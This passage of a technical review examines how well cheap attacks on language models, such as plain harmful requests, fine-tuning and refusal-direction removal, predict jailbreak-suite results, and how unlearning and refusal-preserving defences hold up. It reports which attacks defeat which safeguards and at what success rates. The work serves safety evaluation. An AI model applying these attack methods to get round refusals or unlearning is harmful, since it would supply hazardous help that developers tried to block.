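The two columns rank the models identically, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.63 because the relationship isn't linear. From model A to model D, the plain request's success rises by less than five points while the suite's rises by 77. From D to E, the plain request's success rises by 35 points and the suite's by only five.

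An evaluator could fit a curve instead of a line, but that would require more accurate rates than 300 requests can provide. If a model answers one plain request out of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Under the formula above, the suite could succeed on from less than 1% to 67% of requests. Plain requests can still show that one model is probably more robust than another, even when they can't show whether either is safe.

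The two stronger methods often had much higher success rates than the plain request. This made their relationship to the suite closer to linear, but it may have made some models harder to tell apart, because an attack that succeeds on nearly every request against several models can't rank them.

The mix of models affects how impressive a rank correlation of 0.94 is. Suppose a collection has ten fragile models and ten robust ones, and a predictor separates the two groups perfectly but orders the models within each group at random. Its Spearman correlation would average 0.75. To reach 0.94, it would need a correlation of about 0.76 within each group. The plain request therefore probably does more than separate fragile models from robust ones. A correlation among the robust models alone would be better evidence, since those are the models developers would have trouble choosing between.

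Beyer and colleagues also tested whether low-compute measurements could help developers decide when to stop safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, another name for the RR method, and varied the number of training steps from 1 to 300. The plain request again had the highest rank correlations. This application is useful, but it is an easier test than ranking unrelated models.

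### Why fifty requests are too few

The embedding attack ranked models better than the plain request with fewer than 50 requests, but the plain request did better from 50 upwards. The plain request does worse on small samples because too many models score zero, and those models are tied however much they differ under attack. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has a 61% chance of answering none of 50, but only a 5% chance of answering none of 300.

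The problem grows as models improve. If a model answers one request in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Beyer and colleagues expected more robust models to need more requests, so the threshold of 50 applies only to open models like the ones they tested.

Asking the same question repeatedly is another way to avoid zeros. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, generated with a common setting that adds some randomness, a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions judged at least one response successful for 50% of the requests. At one second per response, 100 responses would take less than a tenth of the suite's time. Nobody has tested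 whether repeated asking ranks models better than a single response does, and each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Sampling error affects the suite's rates too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%. They also ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and permitted tokens. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% when they left out the system message that normally opens a conversation. A predictor that one team fits to its own suite may therefore fail on another team's version of the same attacks.

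### A suite's ranking may not apply to each attack

The suite's success rate combines six attacks, and a predictor of the combined rate need not predict any one of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures for variants of a single attack that make the difference clear:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

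union coverage = share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds

If two variants each succeed on 40% of requests, the sensitivity is zero regardless of which requests those are. The union coverage is 40% if they succeed on exactly the same requests and 80% if they never succeed on the same one. Beyer and colleagues measured something like union coverage across six attacks, so a model could rank as fragile because one attack works very well on it or because several attacks each work on different requests.

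*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a small comparison of seven models, shows how success rates can depend on the choice of attack. It used 50 prompts of each kind per model. The table gives success rates for plain requests, requests framed as hypothetical and requests in disguised wording. The last two columns cover all five kinds of prompt, scored in two ways.

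| Model | Plain | Hypothetical | Disguised | All, judged by content | All, judged by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 94% | 72% | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 82% | 60% | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 66% | 62% | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 56% | 56% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 32% | 62% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 26% | 60% | 18.4% | 40.8% |
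| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 18% | 64% | 17.2% | 16.8% |

The models rank in much the same order by success rate on plain requests as under hypothetical framing, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 despite four ties at zero. The correlation between plain requests and disguised wording is only 0.43. Disguised requests hardly distinguish the models, because their success rates vary no more between models than chance could explain. For example, Mistral-7B answered 46% of plain requests and Llama-3-8B answered none. The two models also differ greatly under hypothetical framing, but with disguised wording their rates are 72% and 64%.

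Seven models are too few to show how common this is. The comparison also counted partly harmful responses as successes, and the judge rated only 7.1% of the responses to disguised requests as fully harmful. Disguised wording may look equally effective on every model mainly because it often produces partial answers.

### Predicting across topics

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 79 models using 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful requests sorted into 11 topics and the rest harmless. Because the categories are topics of harm rather than kinds of attack, the study does not extend prediction from one kind of attack to another. All the harmful prompts came from a single benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and the team sent only the last message of each conversation.

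Their method compares a new model with models that evaluators have already tested:

1. Send the same small set of prompts to every model and turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Measure how far apart each pair of models is by the average difference between their responses.
3. Place the models in a space with eight dimensions that preserves those distances as closely as possible.
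4. Predict the new model's success rate from those of its neighbours.

They repeatedly fitted the method on 50 models and tested it on the other 29. The best version combined the prediction with the success rate on the small set of prompts. With 50 prompts, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models with an average precision of 0.94, where random guessing would score about 0.25. With ten prompts, it scored 0.84.

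Responses to one topic also helped predict success rates on the others, and responses to harmless prompts did about as well as those to a typical harmful topic. This suggests that models differ in how readily they comply across subjects, which may help explain why plain requests rank models well. Testing predictions on 29 models that were not used in the fitting is more demanding than computing a correlation. But an evaluator worried about new jailbreaks needs a test that holds out attacks rather than models, and the study doesn't show whether success with one attack technique predicts success with another.

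The comparison with neighbours helped mainly when there were very few prompts. With five prompts, the combined method reduced the average error by about five percentage points compared with using the success rate on those prompts alone. With 50 prompts, it reduced the error by only 0.2 points.

### When the judge is wrong

A correlation between two attack success rates can be too low or too high because of errors in scoring. If the errors for the two attacks are independent, they weaken the correlation:

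measured correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

Here a and b are the shares of the variation in each set of rates that reflect real differences between models. If both are 0.8, a perfect correlation will appear as 0.8.

Errors that the two attacks share inflate the correlation between their measured success rates. For example, a judge may mistake one model's style of refusal for compliance, which raises that model's measured rate under every attack. If two attacks have unrelated true success rates, and the variance of this bias across models is half that of the true rates, the measured rates will correlate at 0.33.

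Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on three models and scored the responses in several ways. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model scored the responses using StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 responses they checked from one model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

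The three models kept the same overall order under every scoring method, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. This is mildly reassuring for predictors that only rank models, but three models can easily keep their order by chance. In the seven-model comparison, switching from the content judge to the rule-based one moved Llama-3.1-8B from sixth most vulnerable to first, and the overall rates under the two judges have a Spearman correlation of only 0.38. Across the 79 models of Helm and colleagues, a list of refusal phrases and a language-model judge agreed much better, at 0.87. That is still below the 0.94 reported between plain requests and the whole suite, so changing the judge could alter a ranking more than replacing the suite with plain requests did.

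Judges also make errors that comparing them with each other won't reveal. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the harmful responses must be the minority because it also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings.

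The team then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful according to the human labels. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two of them, the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard 3, were the judges in the fast-proxies study, which shares three authors with this one. On plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

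The test included only responses that one judge had already flagged and left out the clear refusals that most judges recognise easily, so these figures don't mean that judges are useless on ordinary responses. But the test covers the responses that decide whether an attack counts as a success. Judges can also miss harmful responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

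False alarms matter most for attacks with many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, a model that never helps will still appear to fail on

1 − 0.999⁷²⁷ = 52%

of requests under a suite of 727 prompts, assuming that the errors are independent. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of each request had the highest success rate of all before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

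Beyer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both of their judges flagged the response. This should remove many errors, but fewer than if the judges made mistakes independently. When Schwinn and colleagues selected responses that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

False alarms could even produce the same relationship between plain requests and the suite. If the judges often flagged a model's harmless responses, its rate would be slightly higher on plain requests and much higher under 727 prompts, as it would be for a fragile model. Judge errors probably don't explain most of the 0.94, since some of the fragile models had little safety training. But they could still affect the order of the robust models, whose ranks depend on a handful of flagged responses.

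People can check this part quickly. A model that answers fewer than 5% of 300 plain requests has fewer than 15 flagged responses, so an evaluator could read all of them in about an hour. Checking the suite is much harder, because 300 requests with 727 prompts each produce 218,100 responses per model. An evaluator could at least read a sample of the flagged responses from each model to see whether the judges make more false alarms on some models than on others.

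## Models defended against one kind of attack

Training a model to resist one attack sometimes helps against others, but correlations among existing models can't show when it will. One unlearning method, which trains against small changes to the weights, also resisted an optimised prompt attack, though perhaps partly because it damaged the model. Training against activation attacks gave little or no protection against prompts and fine-tuning. Two safeguards meant to preserve refusals during fine-tuning were vulnerable to an attack that removes a single direction from the model.

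### Why correlation does not imply transfer

The results of two attacks can be correlated across models because the same underlying property of a model affects both. Training a model against one attack may change that attack's results without changing the underlying property, leaving the other attack as effective as before.

Suppose that each attack's gain is the sum of a weakness that both attacks exploit and a part specific to that attack:

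gain of A = w + a
gain of B = w + b

Let w have a variance of 80 across existing models, and let a and b each have a variance of 20, all independent. The two gains then correlate at 0.8. If A gains 25 points less on one model than on another, the best guess is that B also gains 20 points less on the first model.

Now a developer trains a model against A until A's gain falls from 30 points to 5. If the training reduced w, B's gain falls too. If it reduced only a, B's gain stays the same, and the forecast from earlier models is wrong by 20 points. The training loss measures only A's success, so it doesn't favour either outcome. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure often stops tracking what it used to once people try to improve it directly.

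The problem matters particularly for tampering tests. Only two of the eight methods in the 65-model study, TAR and RMU+LAT, involved training against a simulated attacker. If evaluators adopted a fine-tuning test as their standard, more developers would train against it, and the study's correlations might no longer apply. Better evidence comes from comparing a defended model with an undefended version under an attack that was not used in the defence's training.

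### Unlearning that survives small weight changes

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to unlearning. Other researchers developed SAM to help models perform well on new data. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

For unlearning, the method imagines an attacker who may move the weights θ by a small amount δ, no longer than ρ:

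minimise over θ: [largest F(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λR(θ)

F is the forget term, which is low when the unlearning works, and R is the retain term. Finding the worst δ exactly would be expensive, so the method treats F as a straight slope near θ. If g is the gradient of F, the worst move is straight uphill:

δ = ρg / ‖g‖, which gives F(θ + δ) ≈ F(θ) + ρ‖g‖

The extra term, ρ‖g‖, penalises steepness. Each training step works as follows:

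1. Calculate the direction in which a small weight change would undo the unlearning fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Calculate at this new point how to restore the unlearning.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that correction, along with the usual one for harmless text.

The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for versions of Zephyr-7B before and after relearning on a few passages from the unlearned field. Zephyr scores about 64% before unlearning. The MMLU column shows scores for general knowledge after unlearning.

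| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 passages, seen once | 20 passages, seen three times | 60 passages, seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO+SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff+SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU+SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM slowed relearning for all three methods with almost no loss of general knowledge, but relearning on 60 passages still restored about three quarters of what NPO+SAM had removed. SAM also made NPO more resistant to fine-tuning on news, school maths or film reviews, so the protection extended to another kind of fine-tuning.

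RMU benefited least. Fan and colleagues attribute its weakness to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. When they let the imagined attacker disturb layers 1 to 7 instead of only 5 to 7, the model resisted relearning better. Protection seems to depend on how much of the model the training covers.

None of this guarantees protection, because the main experiments used ρ = 0.01, which is much smaller than the weight changes in real fine-tuning. With seven billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the first step of AdamW, a common training algorithm, moves the weights by roughly 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹), or 0.84. A single step can therefore take the model far outside the region that the training covered. The flatter surface evidently helps beyond that region, but only experiments can show how far.

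### Does the protection extend to prompts?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some transfer from weight changes to prompts. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, and a prompt shifts that input by e. The layer's output is then the same as if someone had left the input alone and changed the weights:

W(x + e) = (W + D)x, where D = Wexᵀ / ‖x‖²

A model that tolerates every small D would also tolerate every small e. But a long adversarial prompt may cause a large shift, and the shift varies from input to input, so a single weight change may not reproduce its effect.

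Fan and colleagues tested this with an enhanced version of GCG. The optimised prompt significantly raised the plain NPO model's score, but the NPO+SAM model's score stayed near its pre-attack level of 26%.

A variant trained against random weight changes instead of the worst ones resisted the prompt as well as NPO+SAM did. But after relearning on 20 passages seen three times, it scored 58%, compared with 41% for NPO+SAM and 63% for plain NPO. An evaluator would have rated the two defended models as equally robust based on the prompt results alone, and the random variant as hardly better than plain NPO based on the relearning results alone.

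To explain the transfer, the team compared each unlearned model's predictions with the original model's, one output token at a time. Under attack, the plain NPO model's predictions differed little from the original's for the first few tokens, and SAM made them differ more. This resembles a known weakness of refusal training, which often affects mainly the start of a response. If a prompt gets the model past those first tokens, it goes on to give the answer it was trained to refuse.

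The explanation is plausible, but a broken model would also differ from the original from the first token. One of the published examples suggests this kind of damage. The plain NPO model correctly answered a multiple-choice question with the adversarial prompt attached, while the NPO+SAM model produced only a repeated character. The paper counts any response other than the right answer as successful unlearning. This criterion is reasonable for measuring whether the attack worked, but it can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that can't respond.

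### Robust models that cannot write

Four methods in the twelve-method benchmark add protection against some attack: NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, TAR and RMU+LAT. Fan and colleagues found that the first three improved resistance to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and an optimised prompt, but that RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on its undefended counterpart.

This evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks, because the three defences that worked against every attack produced models that scored 0.00 on written answers. The one defence that left the model able to write didn't reliably help.

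Damage is probably not the whole explanation. Plain NPO scored only 0.02 on written answers, so NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM improved on a model that already wrote about as badly. That argument is weaker for TAR, because its undefended counterpart, RMU, scored 0.16.

Fan and colleagues argue that RMU+LAT is an exception because it is robust only locally. When they plotted how the loss on hazardous text changes as the weights change, the loss surface was smooth for TAR and irregular for RMU+LAT. They compare this to an older dispute about image classifiers, in which a defence that worked on a network's outputs gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training. But a badly damaged model may also have a smooth loss surface, because small weight changes won't repair it. A fairer test would compare defended and undefended models that write equally well.

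### A second test of SAM

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) tested NPO with and without SAM against a different set of prompt attacks. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. The last three columns show how often each attack got a harmful answer, as judged by a language model.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Conversation | Pre-written start | AutoDAN |
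|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9% | 41.8% | 24.2% | 38.2% | 17.8% |
| NPO | 24.7% | 23.0% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| NPO+SAM | 34.4% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 32.5% | 0.6% |

NPO+SAM almost completely stopped AutoDAN, which, like GCG, searches for prompts automatically. It did nothing against the conversation attack and little against the attack that pre-writes the start of the model's answer. Resistance to an automated prompt search therefore didn't extend even to other attacks that don't change the weights.

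Plain NPO resisted all three attacks slightly better than NPO+SAM, but this is weak evidence that SAM weakens resistance, because the team trained NPO for ten passes through the data and NPO+SAM for four, and plain NPO's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. On a second base model, Ministral-8B, NPO+SAM cut the success rate of the conversation attack from 17.9% to 8.5%, but MMLU fell from 64.0% to 23.8%, so here too damage to the model may account for much of the improvement.

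The conversation attack also has an unusual design. One language model wrote the user's messages, and the original model wrote the replies. Every unlearned model then received the same conversations. Some of the replies may have contained information that the unlearned model no longer had.

### The collapse during relearning

Yan and colleagues also report that NPO+SAM suffers a "catastrophic collapse" under relearning. The phrase refers to the model losing knowledge it was supposed to keep, not to the forgotten text returning.

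The experiment used MUSE Books, where the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep related facts from a fan encyclopedia. The table shows question-answering scores as relearning proceeds. Before unlearning, the model scored 45.9 on the novels and 69.4 on the material to keep.

| Relearning steps | NPO, novels | NPO, material to keep | NPO+SAM, novels | NPO+SAM, material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
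| 0 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 75 | 16.5 | 52.9 | 13.3 | 29.0 |
| 100 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 35.4 | 60.7 |

The drop from 32.8 to 8.7 was temporary. By step 100 of relearning, the NPO+SAM model scored far higher on the material it was meant to retain than it had before the attack. Relearning seems to have repaired general damage from the unlearning while restoring the model's recall of the novels.

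SAM may not be the cause either. After 50 steps of relearning on only 100 examples, NPO+SAM's score on the material to keep fell from 32.8 to 18.4. NPO without SAM, but with extra training on that material, fell further, from 30.3 to 6.0. Both then recovered to about 60. Yan and colleagues suspect that unlearning leaves the weights in an unstable position, where a small update can do widespread harm, which would be consistent with the drops in both methods.

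The main danger for an evaluator is stopping fine-tuning too early. After 50 steps, the NPO+SAM model still scored zero on the novels and would have looked perfectly robust, but after 100 steps it had regained 77% of the original score. A fine-tuning result is therefore a poor upper estimate if the model is temporarily broken when the evaluator measures it, which also testing its general ability would reveal.

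SAM's advantage was also small here. After 100 steps, the NPO+SAM model reproduced passages from the novels less closely than plain NPO, scoring 15.6 against 20.6, but it was slightly better at answering questions about them. In their own tests on MUSE Books, Fan and colleagues had found that SAM gave an advantage of seven points on questions and nine on reproducing passages.

### Training against activation attacks

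RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU. During unlearning, a simulated attacker changes the model's activations on hazardous text, within a set limit, to help the model predict that text. The unlearning has to work despite these changes. If prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness as this attacker, RMU+LAT should resist them better than RMU does.

In the 65-model study, adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to RMU left the model less thoroughly unlearned and made it no more resistant to the strongest attacks. The best RMU+LAT checkpoint scored six points higher than the best RMU checkpoint before any attack. It also scored higher after the strongest prompt attack (39% versus 34%) and the strongest tampering attack (64% versus 57%). Che and colleagues recorded almost identical attack gains for the two checkpoints, and rounding could explain the differences.

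The comparison covers only one checkpoint of each method and uses whichever of six tampering attacks worked best. That was usually fine-tuning, so the result is mainly about whether defending against activation attacks also protects against fine-tuning. It doesn't show that RMU+LAT fails against the activation attacks used in its training.

Yan and colleagues found the same lack of transfer on different models and text. They scored how closely each model could continue passages from the Harry Potter novels; the original model scored 99.7. Relearning on 100 examples for 50 steps raised RMU's score from 0.4 to 91.9 and RMU+LAT's from 1.0 to 93.9. With 200 examples, RMU+LAT scored much higher than RMU at step 50 (75.3 against 33.8) but lower at step 100 (82.2 against 91.0), so neither was consistently more robust.

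A likely reason is that the simulated attacker acts at a single layer, the seventh in Yan and colleagues' version. Fine-tuning can change every layer, including later ones that the training did not have to protect. This matches the result for RMU+SAM, where disturbing more layers during training gave more protection.

### Refusals built to survive fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested transfer between attacks on refusal-trained models. They applied two safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from removing the model's refusals.

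TAR, which also appeared among the unlearning methods, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and then trains the original weights so that the attacked model still prefers to refuse. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. It compares the gradient that would teach the model harmful responses with the gradient that would improve it on ordinary tasks, and trains the two to point in opposite directions:

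SEAM's extra loss = cosine similarity(harmful gradient, ordinary gradient)

At −1, the lowest possible value, each small step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at everything else.

Neither SEAM nor TAR trains against an attacker who skips fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues edited the weights to remove one direction associated with refusal, without any training. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. On the undefended model, the rate rose from 13% to 85%. Starting the answer with a fixed, compliant phrase had much less effect, with success rates of 6% against SEAM and 9% against TAR.

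The result for SEAM is convincing, but the result for TAR is less so. The attack tried up to 96 settings per request and counted a success if any of them worked. When a single setting was chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR, about the same as with no attack. False alarms by the judge could also matter, as they could for the suite of 727 prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 300, at least one of 96 independent attempts would appear to succeed on 27% of requests, even if the model never helped.

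TAR therefore seems to give some resistance to an attack it wasn't trained on. How much is unclear, because the results vary widely between tests. On another set of requests, HarmBench, the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same attack on TAR. Once again, the safeguard that resisted more attacks did more damage to the model. TAR cut the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, whereas SEAM cut it only to 63.0%.

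The same defence can help against one attack and hurt against another. On a small Qwen model, SEAM cut the success rate of direction removal from 70% to 16% but raised the pre-written start's from 27% to 34%. Used together, the two attacks succeeded on 63% of requests, but an evaluator who tested them only separately would have seen at most 34%.

### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate for defended models

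Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models and compared the results with direction removal on BeaverTails, using a different judge. The last three rows include abliteration-resistant training (ART), their own defence, which simulates direction removal during training.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
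| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM+ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR+ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Direction removal succeeded more often than fine-tuning on five of the six models, so fine-tuning did not give an upper estimate of attack success. The five included the undefended model, so the defences alone can't explain the difference. The gap was 22 points on the undefended model, 25 on SEAM and 33 on TAR. TAR probably widened the gap by resisting fine-tuning better than it resisted direction removal.

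The fine-tuning attack was fairly weak, however, because only 100 of its 1,000 training examples were harmful. The rest were film reviews. Stronger fine-tuning might have succeeded more often than direction removal, which may also have had many more attempts per request. The film reviews could also explain why SEAM hardly reduced the success of fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to stop, since they may have offset the damage that SEAM makes harmful training do to the model.

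The result is also consistent with the 64-of-65 finding, which compared fine-tuning with prompts, because direction removal changes the weights and is therefore a tampering attack. The pre-written start, the attack in this study most like a prompt, succeeded far less often than fine-tuning on the undefended, SEAM and TAR models, though the team used only one simple phrase and scored it with a different judge.

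The table also shows that training against one attack can weaken the correlation between its success rate and another attack's. Across the undefended, SEAM and TAR models, the success rates of fine-tuning and direction removal correlate at more than 0.99. Including the three ART models lowers the correlation to 0.38. ART alone cut the success rate of direction removal by 34 points but did not change that of fine-tuning. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but an evaluator who assumed that ART resisted fine-tuning because it resisted direction removal would have been badly wrong.

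ART did help against one other attack, the pre-written start, cutting its success rate on a small Gemma model from 20% to 5%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests in general.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards for open models will have to eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. One way to attempt this is to filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Brief fine-tuning would then uncover little, and an attacker would need enough material and training to teach the model the subject from scratch.

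A model trained on filtered data could resist long fine-tuning and still give dangerous help to an attacker who already has the information. The attacker could put a hazardous paper in the prompt and ask the model to explain or apply it. This requires only general reading and reasoning skills, which filtering leaves largely intact.

A prompt that supplies the hazardous knowledge itself would be a different threat more than a failed prediction, because a fine-tuning test estimates how much of that knowledge an attacker can extract from the weights. The prediction would fail only if the evaluator had claimed that no prompt, including one that supplies the answers, could be more successful than fine-tuning. The fixed prompts in the 65-model study provide almost no evidence about this case.

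An evaluator can measure the two risks separately by asking a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions, with and without the relevant document. The difference between the models' answers without the document shows what filtering removed. If that difference disappears when both models have the document, filtering does not protect against an attacker who can supply it, however well the filtered model resists fine-tuning.

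## Whether one attack can replace a suite

One successful fine-tuning attack is enough to show that releasing an unlearned model's weights would be unsafe, so an evaluator can make that decision without running the rest of the suite. The same result is only weak evidence that prompts will also work, and a failed attack is not enough to clear a model for release in any form.

### An attack from outside the team

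The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied a proprietary prompt attack for the study of 65 unlearned models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the Institute could access it, so the rest of the team could not adjust the tampering attacks to match it. This makes it a better stand-in for an unknown attack than the study's other five prompt attacks. It may not have differed much from them, though, because Che and colleagues ran it with the same data and general approach.

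Fine-tuning did at least as well as the Institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the best of the other five prompt attacks on 64. So on at least four models, the Institute's unfamiliar prompt attack recovered more than fine-tuning and more than any of the five familiar prompt attacks.

If the 65 models were independent, five exceptions would put the true failure rate between 3% and 17%. How the exceptions are spread across methods matters more to an evaluator whose model comes from a new unlearning method. If all five were checkpoints of a single method, fine-tuning would have failed as an upper estimate for one method in eight.

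The correlations were weaker too. Four tampering attacks had correlated fairly well with the other prompts, but only pruning and unrelated fine-tuning still clearly correlated with the Institute's attack, the first new one tested. The embedding and latent attacks did not. Che and colleagues report p values near zero for the two that did, but a modest relationship could also produce such values. With 65 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 has a p value of about 0.001 but accounts for only 16% of the variation.

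### A different biology test

The Institute also supplied its own test of hazardous biology. Scores on this test and on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64, so WMDP-Bio scores account for about 41% of the variation in scores on the Institute's test. Che and colleagues checked whether tampering results could explain any of the remaining 59%.

They fitted a straight line that predicts the Institute's test from WMDP-Bio and calculated how far each model was from the line:

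residualᵢ = Tᵢ − (a + bWᵢ)

Tᵢ is model i's score on the Institute's test, Wᵢ is its score on WMDP-Bio, and a and b describe the line. If the line predicts 35% for a model that scores 41%, the residual is 6 points. An attack's gains add information only if they help predict these residuals.

Without this step, almost any successful attack would look informative. Half-unlearned checkpoints tend to score high on both tests and have little to regain, so the gains would correlate negatively with scores on the Institute's test even if they added no information beyond the WMDP-Bio score.

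Most tampering gains correlated only weakly with the residuals. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning were again the exceptions. Che and colleagues concluded that tampering attacks can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

This is plausible, but the method makes it hard for relearning to do well. They removed the influence of WMDP-Bio from the Institute's scores but not from the attack gains, and in that case

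correlation with the residuals = partial correlation × √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between an attack's gains and the models' WMDP-Bio scores before the attack. The partial correlation removes the influence of those scores from both variables. Gains from relearning depend heavily on how far the score had fallen. If r is −0.9, √(1 − r²) is 0.44, so the observed correlation could be no higher than 0.44 even if the partial correlation were perfect. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning restore less, so their gains may depend less on the starting score, which would raise this limit.

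The two experiments also measured different outcomes. For the proprietary attack, the team compared one set of gains with another, but for the biology test it compared gains on WMDP-Bio with ordinary scores on the other test. A more direct experiment would attack each model once and measure the gain on both tests. Until someone runs it, a developer worried about a task that WMDP-Bio doesn't cover should attack the model and measure its performance on that task.

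### Predicting the worst prompt from a few attacks

An evaluator who can't run every attack might run three or four and combine the results. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum:

predicted worst prompt gain = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The regression predicts a model's largest gain from any of six prompt attacks, including the Institute's. The x values are the model's gains under three attacks, and the b values are the coefficients that give the best fit.

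To imitate an evaluator who receives a model made with an unknown method, the team set aside every checkpoint from one unlearning method, fitted the regression on the rest and used it to predict the gains of the excluded checkpoints. It repeated this for each method and averaged the results. This is a much better test than a correlation because the regression has to work on a kind of model that was not used to fit it.

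They measured success with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the regression) / (mean squared error of a constant guess)

The constant guess is the average gain of the models used for fitting, since an evaluator would not know the new method's average. An R² of 0 means the regression does no better than this guess, and an R² of 1 means it makes no errors.

The table shows the five sets of three attacks with the lowest typical error (the square root of the mean squared error).

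| Attacks in the set | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, PAIR, embedding attack | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Hand-written prompt, AutoPrompt, LoRA relearning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| BEAST, AutoPrompt, LoRA relearning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| GCG, PAIR, unrelated fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| Hand-written prompt, embedding attack, LoRA relearning | 4.7 | 0.69 |

The paper gives the first error as "0.0453%", which can't be right. One question out of 1,273 is worth 0.08 percentage points, so an error that small would mean the regression predicts scores to within less than one question. The figures are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make the error about 4.5 percentage points.

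The regression's error of 4.5 points is small compared with the gains from fine-tuning, but not compared with the gains from prompts. On the eight best checkpoints, guessing each model's prompt gain from the average of the other seven gives a typical error of 5.1 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the regression's error covers all the checkpoints and includes the Institute's attack. Even so, the regression is unlikely to help an evaluator choosing between finished models distinguish a gain of 2 points from a gain of 7.

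All five sets include both prompt and tampering attacks. Che and colleagues take this as support for using diverse attacks, but chance could easily produce the same pattern. There are 220 ways to choose three attacks from twelve, and 180 of them include at least one of each type. Five sets drawn at random would all include both types 36% of the time.

### How much tampering adds

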